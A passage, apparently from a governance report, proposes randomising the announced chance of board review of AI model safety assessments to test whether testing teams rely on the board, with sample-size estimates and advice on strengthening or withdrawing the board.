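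### Varying the chance of review at random

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the board from the effects of everything else that changes in a year. At the start of each low-stakes release, a computer randomly assigns the team a 90% or 10% chance of board review, and the team is told which. After the team submits its report, a second random draw at those odds determines whether the board reviews it. The company then compares the two groups' first submissions, including those the board never reads.

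If teams rely on the board, they will do less work when a review is likely. In the model of effort where a caught flaw has no consequences for the team, a team that thinks the board would catch half of the flaws the team misses works about ten days when the chance of review is 90%, and about 16 days when it is 10%. If teams work harder for an audience, they will do more when a review is likely. The two effects could also cancel out, which would be good for the company but wouldn't show that either effect is absent.

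The size of the experiment depends on what the company wants to detect. The table assumes the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and three suitable releases a month. It also assumes that hours per release have a standard deviation of 100. For detection rates, each release has five planted flaws, and the required sample sizes are 80% larger than for independent flaws because a careless team tends to miss several at once.

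| Difference between the groups | Releases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours fall from 400 to 320 | 52 | 17 months |
| Detection falls from 80% to 60% | 60 | 20 months |
| Detection falls from 80% to 70% | 212 | 6 years |
| Detection falls from 80% to 77.8% | About 3,900 | Over a century |

The last row shows the fall that would cancel the benefit of a sanity check. No company has enough teams to detect a fall that small, so the experiment can find large effects but can't rule out harm from a weak board. It needs the fewest teams when it measures hours or completed tests. Giving each team both announcements in random order would reduce the number of teams needed, because teams differ so much, though habits from one release may carry over to the next. The company should also write down in advance which comparison will count, as Cymek did when she registered her study before running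 it.

The company should tell staff that it varies the chance of review and studies the results. The odds it states must be true, because a team that discovers they were false will also ignore the next scope statement.

The experiment should exclude high-stakes releases. Teams that expect a review may assess risks less thoroughly, and most releases in the other group get no second check, so releases in either group may expose the public to a risk that the company could have avoided. Someone outside the team should decide which releases are low-stakes before the draw, and remove any that turn out to be more dangerous. This limits what the company learns, because teams may behave differently with dangerous models. They may work harder because they have more to lose, or rely on the board more because they expect a more careful review.

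### What to do when a team relies on the board

Weak evidence is enough for the board to return a report, because doing so takes a few days at most. The board names the missing tests, and the team runs them before the release. If the logs show that the team has been testing only three languages since the spring, it also has to test the other nine on every model released since then.

Someone should then ask the team what it thought the board would check. If the answer differs from the scope statement, the statement should be corrected to name the tests that the team left out. If the team knew that nobody would repeat those tests, rewording the statement won't help, and the company should look at its penalties and deadlines. A team that didn't have time to test in nine languages needs more time, whatever it believed about the board.

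If the team's detection rate stays low, the board may need more capacity. To break even, q must be at least (p − p')/(1 − p'). If the team used to find 80% of serious flaws and now finds 70%, the board has to catch a third of the flaws the team misses. A board that does sanity checks would need several times as many hours, access to raw results, and probably full-time staff to do this. Teams may also relax further when they hear that the board is stronger, so the company should measure p' again after the expansion.

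If the company can't or won't pay for that, the board should stop reviewing individual assessments and instead review how the company manages risk overall. The teams need notice and enough time to take the work back, and people who have relied on a board for years may do it badly at first. The company could withdraw the board from one team at a time, in random order and starting with minor releases. If testing recovers in the teams that have lost the board but not in the others, that is better evidence of reliance than the original decline. Before withdrawing the board from a team that works on the most dangerous models, the company should hire outside auditors to do full assessments, and keep them until the team's detection rate is back at its baseline.
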